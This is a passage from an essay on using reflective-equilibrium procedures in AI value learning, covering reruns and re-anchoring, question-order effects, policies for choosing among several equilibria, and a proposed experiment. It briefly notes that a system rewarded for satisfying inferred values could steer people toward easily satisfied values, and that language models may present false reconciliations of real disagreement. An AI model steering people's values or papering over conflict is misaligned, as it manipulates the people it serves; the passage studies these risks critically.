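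The best reply is that people also think about one topic at a time, and that most topics have less in common than these two. A program could check for sentences that appear in several topics and merge topics whose results conflict. Whether the merged topics would stay small enough depends on how closely people's values are connected, which is an empirical question.

### Running the procedure again

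A value learner will run the procedure more than once, because people tell it new things and researchers correct its list of arguments. For each rerun, the designers have to decide whether to start from what Anna originally said or from the result of the last run.

Suppose her first run reversed her judgment about the switch. A year later, someone adds the principle from the earlier example, that you may kill one person to save five if you do so by diverting an existing threat, and otherwise may not. It implies all three of Anna's original judgments. With her original weights, hand calculation gives these results:

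| The loop starts from | Faithfulness compares the result with | Verdict on the switch | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her original judgments | Her original judgments | She permits diverting the trolley | 1 |
| The last result | Her original judgments | She forbids it | 0.996 |
| The last result | The last result | She forbids it | 1 |

The program recovers her judgment only in the first row. In the second, it still stores what she originally thought, but the loop starts too far from the better position to find it. In the third, the judgment is permanently lost, and the perfect score does not show that anything is missing.

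Small losses of faithfulness can also add up over repeated runs. Suppose a person begins with views on all 20 sentence pairs of a topic, and each run starts from the last result and reverses one more of them. The program reports a faithfulness of 0.9975 each time, because it compares each result only with that run's starting point. After 20 runs it has reversed all her original views, and the result's faithfulness to them is 0.

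To prevent this, the designers would have to *re-anchor* every run, which means restarting the loop from the person's own judgments and measuring faithfulness against them. Because people change their minds, the system can replace an old judgment when the person makes a new one herself, but it should never do so because the program revised the judgment. It should also keep the old judgment on record with its date.

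A harder problem is telling why Anna's judgments change. After living for a year with a system that treats diverting the trolley as wrong, she may sincerely say that it is wrong when asked again. Her new judgment may reflect a year of thought, or she may have got used to the system's verdict. The dated record at least shows which judgments she made before she saw any output.

### Who asks the questions

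Anna's judgments may change with how the system asks for them. The experiments with philosophers showed that a person's verdict on the switch can depend on whether they were asked about pushing first. Whoever writes the interview or divides the topic into sentences can use this to steer the result. The system may also have a reason to steer it, because if it is rewarded for satisfying the values it has inferred, it does better when people have values that are easy to satisfy.

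Armstrong proposes relying on short hypothetical questions that leave people in a normal frame of mind, and designing the learning so that the system gains nothing by influencing the answers. A designer could also randomise the order of the questions and log it. Nobody could then steer Anna by choosing the order, although the order she happened to get would still affect what she said.

Even if the designers ask everything in several orders and use only the judgments that stay the same, the model fills the resulting gaps. If Anna's view about the switch changes with the order and the designers remove it, she starts with only her judgments about the judge and the bridge. The principle about letting five die accounts for both, so her hesitation becomes a firm verdict that the bystander must not divert the trolley, this time with a perfect score. The system should at least mark such verdicts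 as ones that follow from her theory but that she has never endorsed, and ask her about them before acting on them.

### What to do with several equilibria

Even with a fixed list, fixed weights and an unbiased interview, the procedure may return several results. Emma's tie in case C is a good test, because her two equilibria conflict about whether to break a lunch appointment for an injured stranger. A value learner could respond in at least four ways:

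| Policy | What Emma gets |
|---|---|
| Pick one at random | Either a morality of helping people most or one of always keeping promises |
| Average the results | Support for visiting her aunt, giving to relief and keeping her promises to her dead friend, and an even split on everything else |
| Act only on what all results share | The visit to her aunt |
| Return both results and ask her | Whichever she chooses |

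Picking one of her equilibria at random gives her a complete and consistent set of values, and nobody can rig a fair draw. But the system would have to draw once and keep the result, so chance would decide how she treats injured strangers for the rest of her life. If it drew again for every decision, it could make a pair of choices that neither equilibrium allows. On Monday it might withhold the money she had promised to a rich lender, because the poor need it more, and on Tuesday it might leave the injured stranger by the road, because she had promised to be at lunch.

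In the averaging row, an accepted sentence counts as 1, a rejected one as 0 and no view as a half. Averaging keeps the judgments that one result supports and the other doesn't deny. This is sensible in Emma's case, but with three or more results it can produce the same kind of contradiction as a majority vote. It also leaves the question about the stranger unsettled. In a scheme with strengths, such as Armstrong's, an even split could lead to a compromise, but Emma has no compromise available because she either stops for someone or doesn't.

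Acting only on what all results share is closest to Yudkowsky's proposal, which leaves options open where the extrapolation diverges and waits for people to decide. This looks like the most cautious policy, but it can leave very little to act on. When Anna dropped her judgment about the judge because David disputed it, she had three tied positions with no sentence in common. Doing nothing also isn't always neutral. A car that is driving Emma to lunch and has no instructions about the stranger will drive past him, which is what the morality of promises requires. Yudkowsky can reply that he was thinking of a system powerful enough to reshape the world. If that system holds back, people go on making their own decisions, which is a better default than a car that keeps going.

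Brophy would compare the equilibria by explanatory power, scope, fit with the facts and simplicity, as scientists compare theories. These criteria may settle many ties, but not Emma's, because her two principles are mirror images of each other in the pool.

The remaining option is to ask her. Yudkowsky wanted an early version of his system to do something similar. When the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess. Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023), in *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, make consultation routine. In their example, a software agent helps a person who wants to negotiate fairly. Fairness could mean sharing in proportion to what each side invested, sharing equally, or giving more to the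 side with the greater need. The agent can calculate measures of fairness and point out anomalies, but the final agreement has to come from the person. The two explain their reasons to each other and log the reasoning behind any change to the system.

Jonker and colleagues deny that wide reflective equilibrium provides "quasi-algorithmic procedures" for moral decisions, and think it matters because it makes justifications open to others. The formal models show that at least a narrow version can be written as an algorithm. Even so, the record of how the program reached each result may be more useful to Emma than the results themselves. It would show her that the two runs diverged when the program chose between two pairs of principles, and she could consider that choice directly. This also fits Carlsmith's concluding suggestion that one treat idealised versions of oneself as advisers one may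 or may not follow, because at some point a person has to create her values by choosing.

Some set-ups have many global optima, and a person asked to choose among them can't compare dozens of moral positions every time her assistant is unsure. Well-chosen questions would reduce the burden, since three yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to eight results. But whoever chooses the questions again has some influence over the result. Armstrong also notes that if an AI system announces someone's true preferences, she is likely to answer "no" whatever they are, and he suggests involving her in constructing them from the start.

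How the system presents the alternatives also matters. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, thinks language models could support wide reflective equilibrium by finding counterexamples and inconsistent judgments, but warns that they may produce "polished reconciliations where genuine disagreement remains". He suspects that their training favours a calm institutional tone that acknowledges every side and recommends compromise, so that one moderate answer can hide several groups of people with incompatible values. Such a model might tell Emma that she values both generosity and reliability and balances them according to the circumstances. She would probably agree, but her agreement would not settle whether to stop for the stranger. It would be safer to show her the two lists of verdicts as the program produced them, and let a language model explain individual sentences if she asks.

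Asking seems the best of the four policies when the system can wait. When it can't, it could act on whatever all the results share. To prepare for decisions on which the results differ, it could ask beforehand about those that are most urgent or hardest to reverse. A random pick is defensible only when the system must act, has had no chance to ask, and can't treat inaction as neutral.

### A test of the step

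Since these objections mostly concern how often things go wrong, an experiment could answer many of them. It should begin with a subject where the answers are known, such as probability. Researchers could ask people about games of chance, where their judgments often conflict and some are false, and run the model on each person's answers. The model would have to remove more false judgments, and fewer true ones, than three simpler methods: leaving the answers as they are, the conservative streamlining that Freivogel used for comparison, and asking a language model to summarise the person's views. If it can't, there is little reason to trust it with judgments about promises.

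For moral judgments, the researchers need a different measure. Suppose they interview 300 people about 16 cases of lying and promising and fix the weights in advance. For each person, they pick two judgments that the model would reverse and two control judgments that the person holds about as firmly but the model would keep. They write an argument of similar length and quality against each of the four. Two weeks later, an interviewer who doesn't know which judgments are controls presents the arguments in random order and asks whether the person now accepts each reversal.

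The controls are essential because people sometimes accept any decent argument. If they accept the model's reversals no more often than the control reversals, the procedure has contributed nothing beyond persuasion. With 600 reversals of each kind, a difference between 50 and 40 per cent would be about three and a half times its standard error if the answers were independent. Answers from the same person are not quite independent, so the analysis would have to allow for that.

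Researchers can use the same interviews to measure how much the designers influence the outcome. Two teams would each write a list of sentences and arguments from the transcripts, without consulting each other, and run the model on it. The researchers would also ask the interviewees the original questions again after two weeks, to see how often their answers change on their own. If the two lists lead to different verdicts on a case more often than the interviewees change their answers, the choice of list affects the outcome more than the normal instability of human judgment does, and the step isn't ready for use.

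Finally, researchers could test for false reconciliation by combining the answers of two people who clearly disagree and presenting them as one person's. A good synthesis step should return two positions or point out the conflict. If it returns a single moderate position, it has failed the test, even if that position sounds reasonable.

If most people reject the changes that a system has made to their values, even after hearing the reasons and having time to think, it is hard to argue that the system is acting on their behalf. The designers can draw this conclusion without treating people's opinions as the final standard. It therefore holds even if, as a constructivist might object, a person's opinion two weeks later has no more authority than the procedure and can't show whether the resulting values are correct.
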